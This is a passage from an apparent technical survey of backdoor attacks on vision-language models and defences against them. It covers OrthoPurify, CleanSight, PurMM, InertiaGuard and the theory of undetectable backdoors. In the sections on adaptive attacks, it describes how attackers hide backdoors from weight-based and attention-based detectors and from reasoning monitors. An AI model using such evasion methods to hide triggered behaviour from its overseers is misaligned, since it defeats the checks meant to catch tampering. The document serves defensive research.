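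The same approach works for a model whose true answers lie close to a linear function. Given an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates from the two answers to x*. Each point, taken alone, is a uniformly random input, so it rarely lands where the model is badly wrong. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median as the final answer. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on the number of input values n, whereas learning the function from scratch takes more examples as n grows.

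The repair method requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of random tests. High accuracy on clean inputs can't rule out a backdoor, but here it's enough for the repair to work, provided the method's other assumption holds. That assumption concerns the true answers, which the attacker doesn't control.

For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, the 2024 paper shows how to extract a whole clean model. The defender queries the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled data. The extracted model has almost exactly the same distribution whichever accurate model the attacker supplied, so the attacker has practically no influence over it.

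These guarantees are far from covering a vision-language model. In the basic linear method, errors grow roughly in proportion to n. For polynomials of degree k, they can grow by a factor of about (nk²)^k, which is several hundred billion for a quadratic function of a small image. The method also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a region. Images with evenly random pixels look like static, and we can learn little about a model's answers to static from its accuracy on photographs.

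Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) show that if the true answers follow no pattern, the model's answers elsewhere give no information about the answer at x*. Any method that removes a backdoor through queries then takes at least as much work as training a new model. They also describe a paper by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), which proves that a defender who can read the model's code succeeds for some classes of function and fails for others. The true answers to questions about photographs clearly follow patterns, but nobody has shown that they have the kind of structure these proofs require.

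## Finding and removing a backdoor from the weights

Repairs with a mathematical guarantee do not yet work on vision-language models, so defenders rely on methods tested only by experiment. One of the most successful is OrthoPurify, which Yang and colleagues introduced in October 2026. The section on measuring stealth includes clean scores from the same paper. OrthoPurify edits the weights once, before anyone uses the model, while other defences leave the weights alone and inspect each query.

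### Directions of change

OrthoPurify suits a developer who let someone else fine-tune a model's adapter and doesn't trust the result. The developer has the suspect weights W, the original public weights W₀ and a few clean examples. Subtraction gives the change that fine-tuning made:

ΔW = W − W₀.

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, so ΔW describes how fine-tuning altered the output for every possible input. Singular value decomposition splits it into simple pieces:

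ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the input space, at right angles to all the others. Each piece multiplies the input's component along v by the singular value σ and adds that much of u to the output. The pieces are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest, so the first few show where fine-tuning changed the matrix most.

Suppose a matrix had only two inputs, one for the amount of fur in the picture and one for the amount of yellow square, and fine-tuning changed it by

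ΔW = [ 3 0 ; 0 2 ],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The decomposition is easy to read off. Fine-tuning changed the response to fur with strength 3 and the response to yellow squares with strength 2. Now suppose brief training on clean pictures changes the matrix mainly along the direction (0.98, 0.17). This is 10° from the fur direction and 80° from the square direction, so clean training accounts for the first change but not the second. Deleting the second leaves [ 3 0 ; 0 0 ]. Fur keeps its new effect, and a yellow square has only the effect it had before fine-tuning.

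A real adapter has far more inputs, so OrthoPurify takes the ten strongest directions of the suspect change and the ten strongest from clean training, and measures the principal angles between the spaces they span. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between two further directions, each at right angles to the one already chosen from its space, and so on. For example, two pages of an open book share the spine, so their first principal angle is 0°. If the book is open at a right angle, the second is 90°.

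If the columns of V and V_clean hold the two sets of directions, a second decomposition gives all the angles at once:

Vᵀ V_clean = P · diag( cos θ₁, …, cos θ₁₀ ) · Qᵀ.

Yang and colleagues first looked at five directions per side for six attacks on LLaVA. Most angles were below 30°, but in every attack one exceeded 70°. They call such directions hijacked because they think backdoor training has diverted them from the task. The singular values were almost the same as in clean training, so checking the size of the changes would have revealed little.

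### The projection

OrthoPurify treats every direction with an angle above 50° as hijacked. It collects these directions as the columns of a matrix D, which consists of the corresponding columns of V·P, and computes

W_repaired = W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ.

Multiplying an input by D·Dᵀ keeps only the part that lies along the hijacked directions. The repaired adapter handles that part as the original weights would have, and its fine-tuned behaviour on the rest of the input is unchanged.

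The clean reference comes from eight training steps on 64 clean examples. That is too little training to produce a good model, but after only two steps, the hijacked directions found this way had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to those found with a fully trained clean model. Yang and colleagues explain this with a bound showing that averaging the training signal over T steps shrinks its random part roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so a few steps suffice if the main directions are much stronger than the rest. They treat successive steps as independent samples, which is reasonable only near the start of training.

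They also tested whether it matters which directions the method removes. When they removed the same number at random from the strongest ten, the attacks still succeeded 37% to 71% of the time on average, with single draws ranging from 0% to 100%. Removing the best-aligned directions left four of the six attacks partly working, with success rates of 4% to 93%, and the caption score was 8 to 16 CIDEr points lower than after removing the hijacked ones. When they kept only the hijacked directions and discarded the rest of the change, the success rate was low, so the backdoor apparently also needs some of what the adapter learned for its normal task.

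### Six attacks on two models

The main tests covered captioning and question answering on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with 512 images per setting. In four of the six attacks, the attacker's phrase replaced the answer. In the other two, TrojVLM and VLOOD, the phrase appeared inside an otherwise normal answer.

Yang and colleagues compared OrthoPurify with four older defences, most of them designed for image classifiers. The simplest continues training on 1,000 clean examples. Fine-Pruning first removes the neurons that are least active on clean data, since a backdoor may be using them, and then trains on clean examples. Adversarial pruning looks for the neurons that cause the most damage when disturbed. Channel pruning removes parts of the adapter with unusually large weights and needs no data. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the six attacks.

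| Defence | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82–100% | 92–100% | 96–100% | 97–100% |
| Further clean training | 28–98% | 88–99% | 5–96% | 0–94% |
| Fine-Pruning | 1–87% | 0–98% | 1–97% | 0–100% |
| Adversarial pruning | 9–86% | 0–99% | 96–100% | 95–100% |
| Channel pruning | 1–60% | 4–94% | 94–100% | 93–100% |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

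On LLaVA captioning, further training on clean data left attack success above 83% for five of the six attacks, and at 28% for the sixth, VLOOD. Clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so training on them presumably does little to change the model's response to it. Even when clean training removed the backdoor, it could severely damage normal performance. On Qwen3-VL question answering, it cut the blended attack's success rate from 97% to 0.2%, but the clean score fell from 83.6 to 8.7.

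The older defences left in place at least 93% of the change along the hijacked directions, measured by its squared size, while OrthoPurify left at most 17%. This may explain why a backdoor suppressed by pruning was easy to restore. As few as 50 new poisoned examples returned the pruned models to high attack success rates, while the backdoor returned much more slowly in the models repaired by OrthoPurify.

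OrthoPurify was also fast, taking 46 seconds on one GPU, compared with 25 minutes on two GPUs for further clean training and more than two and a half hours for adversarial pruning.

A result of 0 out of 512 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, and it means only that the attacker's exact phrase never appeared. The main results include no other measure of the answers to triggered images, though the published examples are ordinary, accurate captions.

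After repair with OrthoPurify, clean scores rose in 15 of the 24 combinations of model, task and attack, and fell in nine. The largest gain was on captions from LLaVA attacked with TrojVLM, from 107.7 to 130.1. The largest loss was on questions for LLaVA attacked with VLOOD, from 70.2 to 61.4, which is probably too large to be chance. VLOOD had reduced Qwen3-VL's clean captioning score to 25.0, and the repair did not change it, so OrthoPurify can remove a backdoor without undoing other damage from the same training.

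The method also worked in smaller tests, reducing attack success to 0% both when the attacker had fine-tuned the image encoder as well as the adapter and when the attacker had fine-tuned all 7 billion weights.

### Harmless models

Yang and colleagues applied the same procedure to models fine-tuned without any poison:

| Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, captions | 125.2 | 133.1 |
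| Qwen3-VL, captions | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| LLaVA, questions | 71.0 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 84.2 | 85.9 |

In all four cases, the method found directions above the threshold and removed them. An angle of more than 50° therefore doesn't prove tampering, and an owner can't use OrthoPurify to find out whether a model had a backdoor.

Yang and colleagues recommend it as a routine precaution that does negligible harm to a clean model. That seems too generous for LLaVA, whose question-answering score fell by 4 points. They attribute the gains in the main tests to undoing the harm of backdoor training. But the clean LLaVA model gained 8 points on captions, more than most of the attacked models did, which casts doubt on that explanation for some of the gains.

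### An attacker who knows the method

An adaptive attacker can make the hijacked directions look more like ordinary ones by training the backdoor with a penalty on any change outside the directions that clean training would use. Yang and colleagues tested this attack with the BadNets patch on LLaVA captions. The columns on the right show attack success after OrthoPurify at three thresholds.

| Attacker's penalty | No defence | 50° | 30° | 20° |
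|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weak to moderate | 94–99% | 91–96% | 1–25% | 0% |
| Strong | 0–6% | 0–1% | 0% | 0% |

The adaptive attack almost completely defeated the defence at the usual threshold of 50°, but a threshold of 20° stopped the attack. A penalty strong enough to hide the backdoor better also destroyed the backdoor.

The defender doesn't know whether the attacker has adapted, so the lower threshold would have to be the default or at least a routine second attempt. Lowering the threshold can reduce caption quality on clean inputs, because many ordinary directions differ from the clean reference by up to 30° and the method then removes some of them. For the weak to moderate penalties, clean caption scores changed by between +5 and −9 CIDEr points. Yang and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold while watching the clean score, which is sensible but leaves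 the defender to decide how much loss to accept. Every success rate in this experiment is a multiple of 1/128, so it probably used 128 images, and a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

A second adaptive attacker tried to move the backdoor out of the ten strongest directions and into ones that OrthoPurify doesn't check. The attack still worked at least 99% of the time without a defence, but at most 7.6% of the time after the repair. Both experiments cover one trigger, one model and one task.

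### What the method needs

OrthoPurify requires the original weights and some clean examples, and the backdoor must have been introduced through fine-tuning. The clean examples are the easiest requirement to meet. Eight were enough to stop the four attacks in one test, and examples from another dataset or task also worked. However, when their captions came from a different source or were in a shorter style, the repaired BadNets model lost about 10 CIDEr points.

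OrthoPurify's need for the original weights is a stricter requirement, and it limits the method's use against BadVision, the attack on the image encoder. In a test, OrthoPurify lowered BadVision's success rate from 96.88% to 6.84%, not far above the false activation rate of 2.73%, and clean captions improved slightly, from 121.1 to 123.1. But the defender needs the untouched encoder to compute ΔW, and could simply use that encoder instead. The result is therefore evidence that hijacked directions also occur outside adapters, but weaker evidence that OrthoPurify is a practical remedy for BadVision. The method is more useful for adapters, where going back to the original weights would discard the fine-tuning that the developer wanted.

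Subtracting the original encoder's weights hides any backdoor already in them, whether the encoder's maker planted it or trained the encoder on poisoned captions. Defences for CLIP training address that case. OrthoPurify is also untested on backdoors written into the weights without fine-tuning. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated such backdoors with AI agents, but an AI auditor that read only the weights flagged every edited model and no clean ones.

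No independent reproduction of OrthoPurify seems to have appeared yet, although its public code should make one feasible. The nearest support comes from related methods. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* that adapters with backdoors are unusually sensitive to small disturbances. They reset the most sensitive parts to their original values and report attack success rates near zero. Two of them also worked on OrthoPurify, so this is not independent confirmation. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) applies a similar projection to text-only language models. Unlike OrthoPurify, it requires examples of the backdoor in action, because it finds the backdoor's direction by comparing the model's internal activity during triggered and ordinary responses.

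### Inspecting each query

A defender can also leave the backdoor in place and try to block it whenever a trigger appears. CleanSight does this by monitoring how much attention the language model gives to each part of its input. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, found that a triggered image draws attention away from the question. When they forced the model to spread its attention evenly over the image, the backdoor stopped working even though the trigger was still there.

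For each attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention) in a few middle layers, CleanSight calculates

s = attention to the picture / attention to the question.

It then measures how far these ratios are from their usual values:

d = ‖ (s − μ) / σ ‖.

The means μ and standard deviations σ come from 200 clean examples. If d is higher than for 99% of those examples, CleanSight hides the parts of the picture that receive the most attention and lets the model continue.

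On LLaVA questions, the defence detected 97% to 100% of triggered inputs and raised false alarms on 1% to 7% of clean ones, often more than the 1% its threshold implies. The success rate of all six attacks fell below 5% on four datasets. Scores on clean inputs mostly changed little, with some clear exceptions. The VLOOD model's score fell from 66.5 to 53.3 on OK-VQA questions and from 104.2 to 85.9 on Flickr8k captions. Three adaptive attacks, which trained the model to keep its attention looking normal, succeeded at most 7.4% of the time.

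*PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar observation but has no detection step. For every query, it finds the parts of the picture that attract unusual attention, blanks them out and has the model answer again. Detection and false-alarm rates therefore don't apply, and the harm to clean queries is reflected in their scores instead. The attack in these tests used a small black square.

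| Model and dataset | Attack success before | After | Clean score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 99.6% | 0.8% | 87.3 | 84.6 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 84.4% | 4.0% | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k captions | 83.0% | 5.4% | 71.2 | 66.2 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.5% | 8.5% | 97.9 | 90.3 |
| InternVL, IconQA | 93.1% | 31.5% | 97.2 | 93.9 |
| InternVL, Flickr30k captions | 85.5% | 27.3% | 47.8 | 46.2 |

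PurMM is clearly weaker on InternVL. However, its experiments measured whether triggered queries got good answers once the defence was applied, which the main tests of OrthoPurify did not. On ScienceQA, LLaVA answered 83.9% of triggered queries correctly with PurMM and 0.4% without it. PurMM assumes a small local trigger. Jiang and colleagues also tested images with two or three triggers, which raised attack success only to about 3–4%.

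Yang and colleagues compared PurMM and CleanSight with OrthoPurify on the same LLaVA captioning models. All three stopped BadNets completely. TrojVLM still succeeded 50.0% of the time with PurMM and 11.7% with CleanSight, compared with 0% after OrthoPurify. The CleanSight paper had reported 0% for TrojVLM on the same dataset. The two papers share three authors, so Yang and colleagues probably didn't get a different result because they were unfamiliar with CleanSight. The two papers tested models from different training runs with different amounts of poisoned data, which might explain the difference.

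An undefended query took about 1.5 seconds. CleanSight added 50% to that and PurMM 219%, while OrthoPurify added nothing after its initial run. Including that run, OrthoPurify takes less total time than PurMM after 16 queries and less than CleanSight after 68. Per-query methods can still be worth the extra time when no trustworthy original weights exist. *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that needs neither access to the weights nor clean data. It rewords the question and checks how the answer and the model's confidence change.

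### When the attack is in the reasoning

Some newer models write out their reasoning before answering. When the trigger is present, a backdoored model's reasoning may begin correctly and then turn towards the attacker's answer with a phrase like "Wait, let me think". Models without a backdoor also correct themselves this way, so a reader can't rely on the wording to detect an attack.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, introduced a detector called InertiaGuard in October. It compares how much the model changes its mind with how uncertain it was while writing. At each sentence boundary, the detector asks the model for its current probabilities p over the possible answers. For the text between boundaries i and j, it computes

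belief inertia = H − Σ pⱼ · log( pⱼ / pᵢ ).

H is the total entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's token choices. The change in the answer is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which VLOOD also uses. A clean model usually writes some uncertain text before it changes its answer. A model that has learned to switch to a malicious answer does so with little uncertainty, so H is small, the change is large and the inertia is low.

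Low inertia also occurs in harmless steps such as arithmetic, so InertiaGuard checks only passages containing a token whose probability depends strongly on the picture. It tests this dependence by replacing the picture with a black image. It then compares the lowest inertia it finds across the chain of reasoning with a threshold set on 50 clean examples to give a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

The main tests used four attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. InertiaGuard caught 94% to nearly 100% of successful attacks on two benchmarks like those used to plant the backdoors, and 83% to 96% on two unfamiliar ones. CleanSight, designed for models that answer directly, never caught more than 8% at the same false-alarm target, where random guessing would have caught 5%. A vision-language model given the picture and the reasoning caught about 91% of attacks on the familiar benchmarks but only 35% on the others.

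| Defence | Detection rate | False alarms | Added time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanSight | 97–100%, direct answers | 1–7% | 50% |
| PurMM | does not apply | does not apply | 219% |
| InertiaGuard | 83–100%, written reasoning | about 5% | 16% |

The times come from different models and hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

The most effective adaptive attack spread the shift in the model's reasoning over many small steps. It still produced the attacker's answer 80% of the time, and InertiaGuard caught 78% of those cases. The tests counted an attack as successful only if the reasoning contained a recognisable shift, and nearly all the questions were multiple-choice. Detection was less reliable on open-ended questions at low false-alarm rates.

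A 5% false-alarm rate is also a problem when triggers are rare. If one query in 10,000 contained a trigger, InertiaGuard would raise about 500 false alarms for each real one. An operator couldn't investigate them all, and refusing every flagged query would reject one honest query in twenty. CleanSight's false alarms do less harm because the user still gets an answer, though it is based on only part of the image.

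### Why the theorems still hold

The defences above worked against backdoors planted by ordinary training on triggered examples. Goldwasser and colleagues had expected such backdoors to be detectable, so these successes don't contradict the theorems, which concern backdoors built in other ways.

Ordinary training has to make the model respond to the trigger, and in these tests it did so through a few strong directions or a visible shift of attention. The theoretical constructions are designed to avoid such traces. In the construction for random Fourier features, a tester with clean data could train any number of honest models and still see no difference between them and the backdoored one. The tester also has no untouched original to subtract, because the attacker drew the model's random numbers.

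OrthoPurify removes directions from harmless models too, so it isn't a test in the theorems' sense either. Unlike smoothing, it has no guarantee, and its success depends on the backdoor being among the strongest directions of change. Sparse Backdoor, the attack on pretrained classifiers, hides its change to the weights in random noise that affects all directions, so the ten strongest might not include the backdoor. OrthoPurify seems not to have been tested against this attack.

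Some defence papers draw conclusions that are too general. Yang and colleagues say an adaptive attacker faces an "unavoidable trade-off" between hiding a backdoor and keeping it working, and CleanSight's designers argue that a backdoor cannot fully hide its shift of attention without ceasing to work. Their experiments show only that a few specific penalties failed on a few models. The general claim conflicts with the theorems, which show that backdoors can both work and stay hidden in some simpler classes of model. It is still unknown whether anyone can build such a backdoor in a vision-language model with ordinary, readable weights.
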